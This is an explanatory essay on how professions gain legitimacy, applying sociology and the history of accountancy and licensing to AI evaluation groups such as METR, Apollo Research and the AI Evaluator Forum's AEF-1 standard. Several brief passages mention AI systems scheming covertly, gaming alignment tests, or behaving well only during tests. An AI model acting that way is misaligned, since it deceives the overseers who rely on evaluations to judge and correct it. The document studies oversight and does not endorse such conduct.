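# How new expert fields win legitimacy, and what that implies for AI evaluation organizations

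## What are AI evaluation organizations, and why do they need legitimacy?

AI evaluation organizations test AI systems, or examine the companies that build them, and report their findings to people who cannot do this work themselves, including government officials, corporate customers, insurers, the general public and often the AI companies. The field is young. METR, one of its best-known members, published its first results on commercial models in March 2023. By the end of 2026, several frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose models) had promised to admit outside evaluators, and lawmakers had begun to write rules about who may serve as an evaluator.

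An evaluator's report is of little use unless somebody believes it. Doctors and accountants once had the same problem, and sociologists have studied how they overcame it. Two questions are whether AI evaluators can do the same, and whether doing so would lead to judgments that are correct as well as believed.

### Who does the evaluating

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Apollo Research looks for what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its makers did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company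 with a social mission written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026), though people still tend to list it with the nonprofits. It has raised money from investors and is building a commercial product for monitoring AI agents alongside its evaluations.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tests how much models could help someone do dangerous biology. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in the safety documents for major releases. Transluce, another nonprofit, launched in October 2024 and mostly builds tools. It reports that more than 25 organizations have used its software for analyzing the behavior of AI agents, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo. Some evaluators and some of the companies they evaluate therefore use the same software.

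Governments have evaluators of their own. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. (The authors of that long proposal include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in the field they describe.)

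Consultancies and accounting firms are entering the field later and with more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this work. Bias auditors of hiring software are a separate trade, and mostly compare how often a program favors men over women, or applicants of one race over another. They are seldom discussed alongside METR, though they were the first to work under a legal mandate.

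Inspectors in many industries classify assessments by who does them. A company that tests its own product carries out a first-party assessment. If a bank tests a chatbot before buying it, or hires someone to, that is a second-party assessment. A third party is neither the developer nor the customer. Most AI testing has been first-party. Companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Brundage and colleagues point out that the company knows the most about its systems but has the least credibility, while an outsider may have no conflict of interest but too little access to assess the risk. A third-party evaluator is also not necessarily independent, since it may need the company's goodwill to get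 access.

### Measuring a system and auditing a claim

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between "evaluation" and "audit," though the two terms are often used interchangeably. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization running it. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that stated information is accurate, or that a company is meeting the standards that apply to it. Financial auditors, for example, give a formal opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated under accounting rules.

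SecureBio's biology assessment is a clear example of evaluation. SecureBio tested an unreleased model after the developer switched off the model's biological content filter. The model beat every human expert score on questions of expert knowledge. Its results on longer practical tasks, including one in protein design, were strong but less conclusive. These results measure what the model can do, but deciding whether anybody should release such a model also requires a standard for how much capability is too much. OpenAI similarly describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the outside teams apply their own methods.

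The distinction mattered enough to METR that in 2024 it rejected the title of auditor. Some people had assumed that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude, the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2023. METR said the work had been "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations, and had provided no meaningful oversight. Its reasons are a fair guide to what an audit needs. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited. In OpenAI's case, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further to see what it could do with some help), and they never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities they were testing for.

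METR's later work comes closer to an audit. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) examined the argument with access to some non-public material, and its original review concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. An outsider had checked a company's claim and published an unfavorable opinion, which is most of what an auditor does, but METR had no settled standard for how much evidence such a claim requires.

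In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She writes that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful, though they too put the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. They and Cotra disagree mostly about timing. Both sides accept that an audit without a standard is an expert's opinion, and readers have to decide how much to trust it.

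### A service that buyers cannot judge afterwards

That decision is harder than it sounds. Shoppers can judge some goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before they pay, and others, such as wine, by using them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new engine on the bill or only a small adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) lists the ways an expert can exploit this: doing more than the customer needs, doing less, or charging for work never done. It also collects evidence that the worry is reasonable. A Swiss study found that the average person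 was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative, and a US government survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

An AI evaluation is harder to check than a car repair, because a car owner can at least see whether the car starts. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is very unlikely to cause a disaster, and a year passes without one. This is very weak evidence that the evaluator was right, because even a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that year would have caused none nine times out of ten. If the evaluator instead warns that the model is dangerous and the company holds it back, nobody sees what the model would have done.

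Confidentiality further limits what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states its main conclusions freely, but says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment about which redactions matter. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR called deciding which redactions were relevant to its conclusions "a subjective judgment call". Anthropic said the November redactions protected information that could help rival developers. Some secrecy is hard to argue with, because a full account of a model's safeguards would also help people get around them.

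Markets for credence goods do not always fail. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts deal honestly if several conditions hold, including that customers can either verify which service they received or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Members of the public who read an AI evaluation can usually do neither. By contrast, Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find no equilibrium free of fraud in the markets they model. Their result concerns sellers who gain by cheating, so it does not apply directly to a nonprofit that charges no fee. But the nonprofit's readers still usually cannot check its work, so they can miss honest mistakes as easily as fraud.

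The problem is also worse for some evaluations than for others. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anyone can download many of those developers' models and run the tests again. Outsiders can't repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model or a company's internal conduct, and those are the cases for which people most want an evaluator.

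Outsiders who can't check an evaluator's work look instead at who pays the evaluator, where its staff came from and who else relies on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator needs expertise and independence, among other things. Outsiders can find out whether an evaluator owns shares in a company much more easily than whether it can spot a model that behaves well only during tests. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI complained that there was no clear framework for telling which evaluators were trustworthy, and in what areas.

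### Three kinds of legitimacy

Evaluators, then, seek legitimacy. The usual definition comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which treats it as a generalized perception that an organization's actions are desirable or proper by the norms of the society around it. Legitimacy exists in the minds of an audience, and because it is a general perception, it can survive an occasional bad episode. Suchman distinguishes types of legitimacy by what they are based on.

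An organization has pragmatic legitimacy when an audience accepts it out of self-interest. For example, a commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that a market in insurance against frontier AI risk is difficult to start because insurers have no trusted third party to estimate how large the catastrophic risks are. Insurers would support an evaluator that could provide those estimates, whatever they thought of its motives. AI companies also have an interest in outside evaluators, who can vouch for things the companies are unwilling to publish.

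Moral legitimacy is a judgment that the organization is doing the right thing in the right way. METR seeks it by refusing money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have challenged the moral legitimacy of some evaluators by attacking their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. Such attacks can succeed even if critics find no errors in the evaluators' measurements.

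Cognitive legitimacy is the least visible kind, since an organization has it when people understand what it is and eventually take it for granted. Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer say it rests on unexamined assumptions that place an organization in a familiar category. When METR's November assessment came out, Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced its source as "an independent monitoring group". Readers know roughly what a monitoring group is, so they don't have to ask how this one works. "Auditor" is an even stronger category. METR's 2024 clarification is unusual because the organization turned down cognitive legitimacy that the public was already giving it.

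Suchman's kinds of legitimacy do not include accuracy. An audience may consider how accurate an AI evaluator is, but only as far as it can tell, and even insiders have little evidence. SecureBio calls it an open question how scores on its tests translate into real-world risk. Cotra warns that training may simply have taught models to game the tests of their alignment (how well their aims match what their makers intend). An evaluator can therefore be trusted without being accurate, or accurate without being trusted.

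| | Trusted evaluator | Distrusted evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | People act on sound findings | People ignore sound warnings, or pay to repeat the work |
| **Inaccurate** | People act on wrong findings and stop checking | Wrong findings change few decisions |

An accurate evaluator that nobody trusts is a serious waste, and ignoring its warning can lead to the same disaster as believing a false reassurance. But people who distrust an evaluator keep looking for problems or ask someone else to look, while people who trust it stop. An insurer sets its price by the report, a hospital buys the system, and a regulator turns to other business, so if the report is wrong, they all make the same mistake. With a credence good, they may not discover the mistake through ordinary experience before there is an accident.

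A trusted evaluator is also more likely to be challenged for wrongly calling a model dangerous than for wrongly calling it safe. A wrong finding of danger loses the company money, so the company has a motive to contest it, as well as the internal evidence to do so. When the evaluator wrongly calls a model safe, the company benefits, and the people at risk haven't seen the evidence.

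## How does an occupation become a recognized profession?

Doctors, lawyers and accountants also sell judgments that their clients cannot check, and most people trust them anyway. They had to win that trust, and some of them lost it for a time. American physicians had licensing laws in the early nineteenth century but lost their monopoly after rival practitioners campaigned for repeal, according to researchers writing for the London School of Economics. Sociologists disagree about why some occupations succeeded. Some think they earned public confidence by mastering difficult knowledge and serving clients honestly, while others think they organized well and shut out competitors.

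### Wilensky's eighteen occupations

The best-known account of the steps comes from the sociologist Harold Wilensky. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations in the United States. Six were established professions, including medicine, law and accounting. Others, such as nursing and social work, were partway there, and he doubted that advertising and funeral direction belonged on the list at all. For each occupation he recorded when it reached a set of milestones. The established professions had mostly reached them in this order:

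1. People begin to do the work full time.
2. Somebody founds a training school.
3. Universities take over the training, usually within two or three decades.
4. Practitioners form local associations, and then a national one.
5. States pass licensing laws that protect the title or the work.
6. The national association adopts a formal code of ethics.

Each step could plausibly lead to the next. People who earn their living from a kind of work care who else does it. Graduates who have paid for a long training want to keep out people who haven't, and an association lets them lobby for a law to do so. A code of ethics then helps to discipline the members admitted under that law.

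The order was much less regular among newer and marginal occupations. Wilensky attributed the deviations to struggles for power and status, which he thought were common to all occupations. A group that wants prestige can write a code of ethics long before it has much to teach. The sequence also rests on a handful of successful cases from one country, so it is poor evidence that other occupations will become professions by taking the same steps. Leaders of occupational associations still treated it as a set of instructions. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at the paper, Wilensky (1980) wrote that many of them had asked him to help them achieve professional status, but he declined.

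In "The Professionalization of Everyone?" (1964), Harold Wilensky argued that two older features of a profession, autonomous expertise and the service ideal, mattered more than the licenses, certificates and secure jobs that others focused on, which had spread to all sorts of occupations. Autonomous expertise means that practitioners decide how to do the work because nobody else knows enough to decide for them. The service ideal requires professionals to put the client's interests ahead of profit when the two conflict. Wilensky's answer to the question in his title was no, because he expected very few occupations to reach the authority of medicine or law.

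Part of Wilensky's reason concerned the kind of knowledge an occupation has. If it is too general and vague, laypeople feel they have it already. If it is too narrow and specific, it is "easily programmed", and someone can turn it into instructions for others to follow. The best basis for a profession is between the two, a mixture of book learning and supervised practice. Wilensky considered this the most original idea in the paper and was surprised that so few people cited it. An AI evaluator whose whole method is a published set of test questions is near the narrow end, because anyone with access to the model can run the questions.

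Wilensky also surveyed 490 professors, lawyers and engineers about whose approval guided their work. Working in a large bureaucracy damaged the service ideal more than it damaged professionals' autonomy. A strong orientation toward clients weakened colleagues' control over one another. For example, a lawyer who mostly wants to please clients worries less about what other lawyers think. This is a problem for the service ideal, at least in occupations such as auditing, where the client pays for an opinion about itself and the professional's job is not to put the client first.

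### Larson and the control of a market

Professions are usually defended as a solution to the problem of credence goods, which is that clients can't judge an expert's work. Other experts often can, so the public lets them decide whom to train, admit and expel, and in return they promise to serve the public and police themselves. Both sides gain if the experts keep the promise. Wilensky associated this view with the sociologist Talcott Parsons and contrasted it with that of C. Wright Mills, but accepted neither. Mills thought that established professionals could be as venal as used-car dealers and that much of their knowledge was mystification in the service of a monopoly.

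Magali Larson developed the skeptical view into a theory in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). She had begun by studying a failed attempt to unionize architects. Many of them were badly paid and easily laid off, but they replied that joining a union would be "unprofessional". In the existing literature, she read that professions were special because they were learned and trusted, but found no explanation of how they had become so. She argued that in nineteenth-century England and America, groups of reformers carried out what she called a professional project, which turned scarce knowledge into secure income and status.

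Larson revisits the argument in *Professions Today* (2018). Buyers have trouble telling a profession's service apart from rival services, so the profession first has to standardize its providers through a common training that ends in a credential. The training must also become the only way in, or people will take an easier route. But nobody would choose a longer and harder training without some reward, so the reformers have to offer recruits a market sheltered from competition. The market can't supply that shelter by itself, so the reformers must eventually persuade state officials that their service is better than the competition's.

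Sociologists call the result closure, which means restricting who may do a kind of work, usually through credentials or licenses. Closure protects clients from bad practitioners and also protects the income of people already in the occupation, and an outsider often can't tell which purpose a given rule serves. The purpose is clearer for some rules, such as requiring medical students to know Greek, which did not make patients safer. An encyclopedia article, *Professionals and Professionalization*, recounts that the German Physicians' Association for years opposed letting women study medicine, along with young men who had learned Latin but no Greek, because it feared they would lower physicians' prestige compared with lawyers'.

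Larson criticized her own book for treating each profession as a united actor from the start, when somebody had to create that unity. She wrote that she had overlooked that the classic professions were mostly male and white, and that a largely female workforce could block an occupation's rise, as it did for German primary school teachers. She had also generalized from two countries with weak states. In Germany, the state often set the examinations and raised the status of the people who passed them.

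She kept the central claim that knowledge alone never established a profession over its rivals. The historian Matthew Ramsey's comparison of medical monopolies, which she cites, supports this claim. Ramsey found that a strong state could grant a profession power and privilege before it had shown any technical superiority. His finding seriously weakens the public-interest defense, which holds that a profession earns its privileges by being better than its rivals. It also makes official recognition weak evidence of competence, though it doesn't show that professions are useless, since a group can be both greedy and competent.

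### Abbott and the competition for work

Wilensky and Larson both tended to follow one occupation at a time. Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), objected that occupations compete for the same work, so what happens to one depends on what its competitors do. His central term is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognized claim to control a kind of work. Psychotherapists, for example, took over much of the counseling of unhappy people from the clergy. Lawyers and accountants, whose work also overlaps, settled on a way to divide it. New technology can weaken an old claim or create work that nobody has claimed yet.

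Abbott thought an occupation had to press its claim before three audiences. In the workplace, it must get control of the actual tasks. Job boundaries there are loose, and an experienced nurse may do things the law reserves for a doctor. Members of the public must agree that a problem belongs to a certain kind of expert before they take it to one. Courts and legislatures can turn the claim into formal rights, such as a protected title or exclusive control of certain tasks, but these rights are slow to win and slow to change. A claim can succeed with one audience and fail with the others, so an occupation can hold a license that hardly affects who does the work.

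The main resource in this competition is abstract knowledge, which Abbott made the test of a profession. *The professions as an object of study* quotes Abbott's point that any occupation can get a license, as beauticians have, or a code of ethics, as real estate agents have. Abstract knowledge is more useful because it lets an occupation redefine new problems as its own. Medicine did this with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children.

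Like Wilensky, Abbott thought that knowledge could become too explicit. A review of his book, also titled *The system of professions*, recounts how librarians once treated cataloguing as an expert skill, but lower-ranking staff could do it after librarians had written down the rules. The reviewer admires the theory but thinks it can't forecast much, because it has a great many variables and no way to weigh them. It may show where occupations will fight over work, but not who will win.

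Abbott's theory is still useful for a field as new as AI evaluation because it focuses on rivals, which here are nonprofits, government institutes and consultancies. Whichever group gets to define a good evaluation will have an advantage that certification cannot provide.

### Does licensing raise quality, or only prices?

Defenders and critics of professions disagree partly about the effects of restricting entry. If the defenders are right, it should improve the service, especially where clients are bad at judging quality. Larson's account predicts higher incomes for insiders whether or not the service improves. Economists have tested both predictions on occupational licensing, the strictest way of restricting entry.

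About 5 percent of American workers needed a license to work in the early 1950s, and about 22 percent need one now, according to Plemmons and Timmons in *Occupational Licensing*. The economics reference site Econlib lists the usual requirements as schooling, experience, an exam, and personal characteristics such as residence. State boards enforce these requirements. The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth counts more than 1,500 such boards, staffed mainly by volunteers from the industries they regulate.

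The best evidence for the defenders of licensing comes from midwifery. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the laws from general improvements in medicine. Requiring a license reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. They called this the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health.

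Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, studied why states adopted licensing in roughly the same period. They concluded that states did so mainly because specialization and new knowledge had made professional services harder for consumers to judge, not to restrict competition. But they open with an old story in which a governor asks some tradesmen whether they want a licensing law to protect the public or to raise their prices, and their spokesman answers that they want a little of each.

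Research on later licensing is less encouraging. A review from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?*, found no definitive link between licensing and better service. Several of the studies it covers found that licensing raised licensed workers' pay, raised prices and reduced employment. The Institute for Justice has collected earlier studies by occupation, with mixed results. One found fewer consumer complaints about real estate brokers, while studies of teachers' effects on test scores and of dental health found no effect. Seven of the institute's own nine comparisons of states with stricter and looser rules showed no significant difference in quality. In the other two, cosmetologists did better work in New York than in Connecticut and New Jersey, which had stricter requirements.

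The Institute for Justice campaigns against licensing, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity favors free markets, so their choice of studies deserves some suspicion. The midwife study measures what happened when places began to require a license, while the institute compares strict with less strict licensing. Basic training may save lives even if a few hundred more hours add nothing.

What a study can show about licensing also depends on how it measures quality. American Experiment's *Study*, a think tank's summary of research on an online marketplace for home repairs, reports that stricter licensing went with higher prices but not with better reviews or more repeat customers. Those measures are good evidence about what customers notice, but much weaker evidence about hidden faults such as bad wiring inside a wall, which are the main reason for licensing electricians. The midwife study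 avoided this problem by counting deaths.

Licensing boards are also better at keeping unlicensed people out than at removing bad members. Minding the Campus' *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (2025), a review of Allensworth's book, reports her finding that boards are ten times as likely to pursue someone for working without a license as to take up a customer's complaint about safety or malpractice. Some of that gap may exist because a missing license is easier to prove than bad surgery. Still, Larson's theory would predict such a gap for boards run by insiders.

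The evidence that licensing raises prices is more consistent than the evidence that it raises quality, though it can do both. By 1900, doctors knew several ways to make childbirth safer, such as washing their hands, so a state could examine midwives on them. Other occupations may not yet have comparable knowledge to test, which would limit how much licensing could improve their work.

### How accountants got their audit

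Accountants took about eighty years to gain their jurisdiction, which is now one of the most valuable because the law requires companies to buy their opinion.

Accountants in Edinburgh formed a society in 1853 and received a royal charter in 1854. Those in Glasgow received theirs in 1855. Much of their work came from bankruptcies and from estates under court supervision. The historian Stephen Walker has argued that they organized when they did to defend this work against merchants and reformers in London, who wanted to change Scottish bankruptcy law along English lines. This fits Abbott's account of professions competing for control of work. The societies later defended their title too, and in 1893 a Scottish court stopped a rival body's members from using the letters "C.A.", for chartered accountant.

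Scottish accountants didn't follow Wilensky's order. They had an association and a charter long before they had ties to universities, and trained their recruits mainly through apprenticeship. Accountancy in the United States followed the order more closely. The Wharton School, which taught accounting, opened at the University of Pennsylvania in 1881, and a national association followed in 1887. New York passed the first state law for certified public accountants in 1896, and every state had one by the mid-1920s. The national body adopted rules of professional conduct in 1917.

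The New York law protected only the title, so anybody could keep or audit books as long as they didn't claim to be certified. Accountants wanted the certificate anyway, because people with money at stake had begun to ask for an outside opinion. British investors were buying American breweries and railroads that they would never visit, and in 1890 the London firm Price Waterhouse sent an agent to New York to serve them. American banks and shareholders later wanted similar reports. By the 1929 stock market crash, many large companies were paying for audits that no law required.

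The 1929 stock market crash gave accountants the chance to make audits compulsory. At Senate hearings on a securities bill in 1933, Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of certified public accountants, argued that independent accountants should examine companies' financial statements. Some senators, including Alben Barkley, wondered whether government auditors should do the work instead. When Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter said their conscience did.

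Carter's side won. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to provide financial statements certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission and allowed it to require certified annual reports from companies listed on stock exchanges. Congress gave private accounting firms a public duty and a guaranteed market, and let the companies they audited choose and pay them.

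Congress did this in 1933, before the profession had settled what an audit must include. American auditors adopted a rule that they should normally check physical inventories themselves only in 1939, after a large fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. *Auditing of AI* (2024) cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" and thought it mainly produced comfort. The 1933 law is good evidence that accountants had become legitimate, but we can infer little from it about how much fraud they could find.

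### The software engineers nobody licensed

Software engineers in the United States tried to take a similar path at the end of the twentieth century. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license them. Candidates could at first qualify by experience alone, but Texas closed that route in 2006. For several years after that, applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering because software engineering had no exam.

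Several engineering societies and the Texas licensing board set out to fix this. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) argued that software engineers design critical systems such as emergency dispatching and electrical power grids, so those whose work affects public safety should have a license. NCEES, which writes the licensing examinations for American engineers, approved the project after ten state boards sent letters of support. It held the first software engineering examination in 2013.

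NCEES counted only 81 candidates for the software engineering PE exam in five annual sittings, and announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam after April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reported 15 first-time takers in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering.

Tim Miller, who ran the examinations, said the reason was that it is hard to get people to take the test if state boards do not regulate the work. Another problem was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination. IEEE-USA, one of the societies behind the project, acknowledged that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. The occupation was also divided over licensing. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, had opposed licensing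 as premature and said it would do little for the quality of software.

By Wilensky's outward marks, software engineering had done well:

| Step | Public accountancy in the US | Software engineering in the US |
|---|---|---|
| University training | Wharton School, 1881 | First bachelor's program, 1996 |
| National association | 1887 | Computing societies since the 1940s |
| First state license | New York, 1896 | Texas, 1998 |
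| Code of ethics | 1917 | Late 1990s |
| Law that makes companies buy the service | 1933 and 1934 | None |

The last row shows the most visible difference, but that difference can't be the whole explanation. Accountants sought their certificate for decades before any federal law made audits compulsory. It gave them no exclusive right to audit, but they had customers who valued it.

Accountants' customers were outsiders who needed someone to examine a business's finances for them. A shareholder in London could not inspect an American brewery's books, and a creditor had no reason to believe a bankrupt merchant's own figures. The accountant's certificate helped them decide whom to believe. Software engineers mostly work for employers, who have little use for a license because they can read the code, see whether the program runs and fire the person who wrote it. People who depend on the software,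 such as a caller waiting for an ambulance, may benefit greatly from licensing, but they don't hire the engineers.

Accountants also had a distinct product. An audit ends in a signed opinion on a particular set of accounts, so a law can require that opinion, a bank can ask to see it and a court can hold the signer responsible for it. A large program has many authors and changes constantly, and software engineers never agreed on a comparable statement that one of them could sign. Accountants worked in independent firms with many clients, while most software engineers were employees. Larson noticed that many newer expert occupations also developed inside large organizations, and she was unsure whether to call them professions.

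One advantage accountants had was demand from worried outsiders who wanted a signed opinion from somebody independent. After the 1929 crash, those outsiders included Congress. Better knowledge was less clearly an advantage, since nobody had shown by 1933 that auditors were more reliable at their work than software engineers would later be at theirs.

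## Do AI evaluators have the marks of a profession yet?

AI evaluators have reached several of Wilensky's milestones within a few years, but different groups have reached different ones. Associations of privacy specialists and computer auditors issue the best-known certificates. Certification firms follow an international standard when they audit how companies manage AI. The organizations that test frontier models have a code but no exam of their own. Software engineers reached most of the milestones but did not become a licensed profession, so it matters who recognizes each one.

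### Certificates first, schools later

Full-time work came first, as it did in the established professions. METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Transluce and several governments employ people to evaluate AI full-time. AI companies recognize the work by giving these evaluators access and citing their results.

Wilensky's next two steps were a training school and then university training. AI evaluation has mostly skipped both and gone straight to certificates from older associations. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, introduced an exam for "AI governance professionals" in 2024, covering the law, risks and management of AI. ISACA, which has certified computer auditors for decades, followed in 2025 with a certificate in AI audit for people who already hold an auditing credential. Employers can ask for either, but neither is a license. In Abbott's terms, two established occupations are extending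 their claims to new work, as medicine did with alcoholism.

These exams suit people who check whether a company has documented its AI systems and put somebody in charge of them. An exam on how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability would be much harder to write, because experts don't agree on the answers. Universities produce a lot of research on such questions, but no degree is the accepted way to become an AI evaluator.

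IEEE, the engineering society whose American arm helped create the failed software exam, has a certification scheme called CertifAIEd for both products and individual professionals. IEEE trains assessors to apply the scheme's criteria, which cover transparency, accountability, bias and privacy.

The most elaborate system of recognition is for how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers matters such as who in a company is responsible for AI and how the company assesses risks and corrects problems. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it against that standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can check whether a certification body meets them. But the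 auditors look at the company's procedures, so a company could earn its certificate honestly and still release a model that helps somebody make a weapon.

The main association for evaluators of frontier models is the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organizations. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is closer to the auditing of hiring software than to METR's work. Evaluators of frontier models got their main association and a code at the same time, whereas American accountants took thirty years to get from a national association to a code. Transluce's invitation to the Forum's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard at the event, and the Forum published that standard, AEF-1, on December 4, 2025.

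Wilensky suspected that early codes came from a wish for prestige. That may be part of the reason here, but evaluators also had a practical one. An AI company can choose among several small evaluators and may prefer whichever one asks for the least. If the evaluators agree beforehand on the terms they all need, none of them loses work by insisting on those terms, as long as the company can't easily go to someone outside the group.

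Licensing is the least complete step. No state board examines individual AI evaluators the way New York examined accountants. Governments are instead starting to consider which organizations may do certain evaluations, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence those organizations should have. For auditors of hiring software, the steps came in yet another order, because New York City required their audits before anyone had settled who counted as an auditor.

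| Step | What exists | Who runs it | Who recognizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | Jobs at nonprofits, firms and government institutes | Each employer | AI companies and governments |
| Training | IAPP and ISACA certificates, IEEE CertifAIEd | Older associations | Employers and customers who ask for them |
| University training | Research and courses, but no standard degree | Individual universities | No common body |
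| Association | AI Evaluator Forum, International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Transluce chairs the Forum | Mainly other evaluators |
| License | None for individuals, but accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems | National accreditation bodies | Customers of certified companies |
| Code | AEF-1, and the older associations' codes of ethics | The Forum, ISACA and others | Evaluators who adopt AEF-1, and certificate holders |

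### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the Forum's *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that an evaluator can complete and publish with its report. METR (2025), whose staff helped write it, describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation, whereas codes of ethics in older professions usually govern a member's conduct in general. An organization might therefore meet the conditions on one project but not the next.

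Under Section 2.2, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. A subsidiary of OpenAI, for example, could not present its tests of OpenAI's models as independent. The clause does not rule out weaker ties, such as owning a few shares in the evaluator.

For those weaker ties, Section 2.3 requires an evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes, and the checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or one of its direct competitors. So the standard forbids control by the company but lets an evaluator keep many lesser conflicts if it discloses them.

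The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about evaluators who get continuing access to a company's systems and staff. It states that these evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings, and should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. The company may still pay them an ordinary fee whatever the result. Accountants charge such fees too, and they have still wanted to keep their clients.

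Each member organization decides much for itself. For example, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from AI developers for evaluations or products, but it must disclose when an evaluation was paid for and require the developer to do the same. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, though donations from OpenAI and Anthropic employees made up 38 percent of its revenue in 2025.

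Even an independent evaluator can miss a problem if the company shows it very little, and readers can't allow for that unless they know what the evaluator saw. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it analyzed lacked crucial context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. The Forum's letter therefore calls on evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and to keep full editorial control.

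Evaluators have not always had that control. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Readers know about the veto, but they can't know whether METR would have written the same report without it.

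### The gaps in the text

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued in late November that the Forum's members were closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, citing shared funders, overlapping boards and people who had moved between the organizations. Some people involved with the Forum responded by sending Bak-Coleman the AEF-1 standard, which did not reassure him. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on December 3, compared the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science and listed what he considered loopholes.

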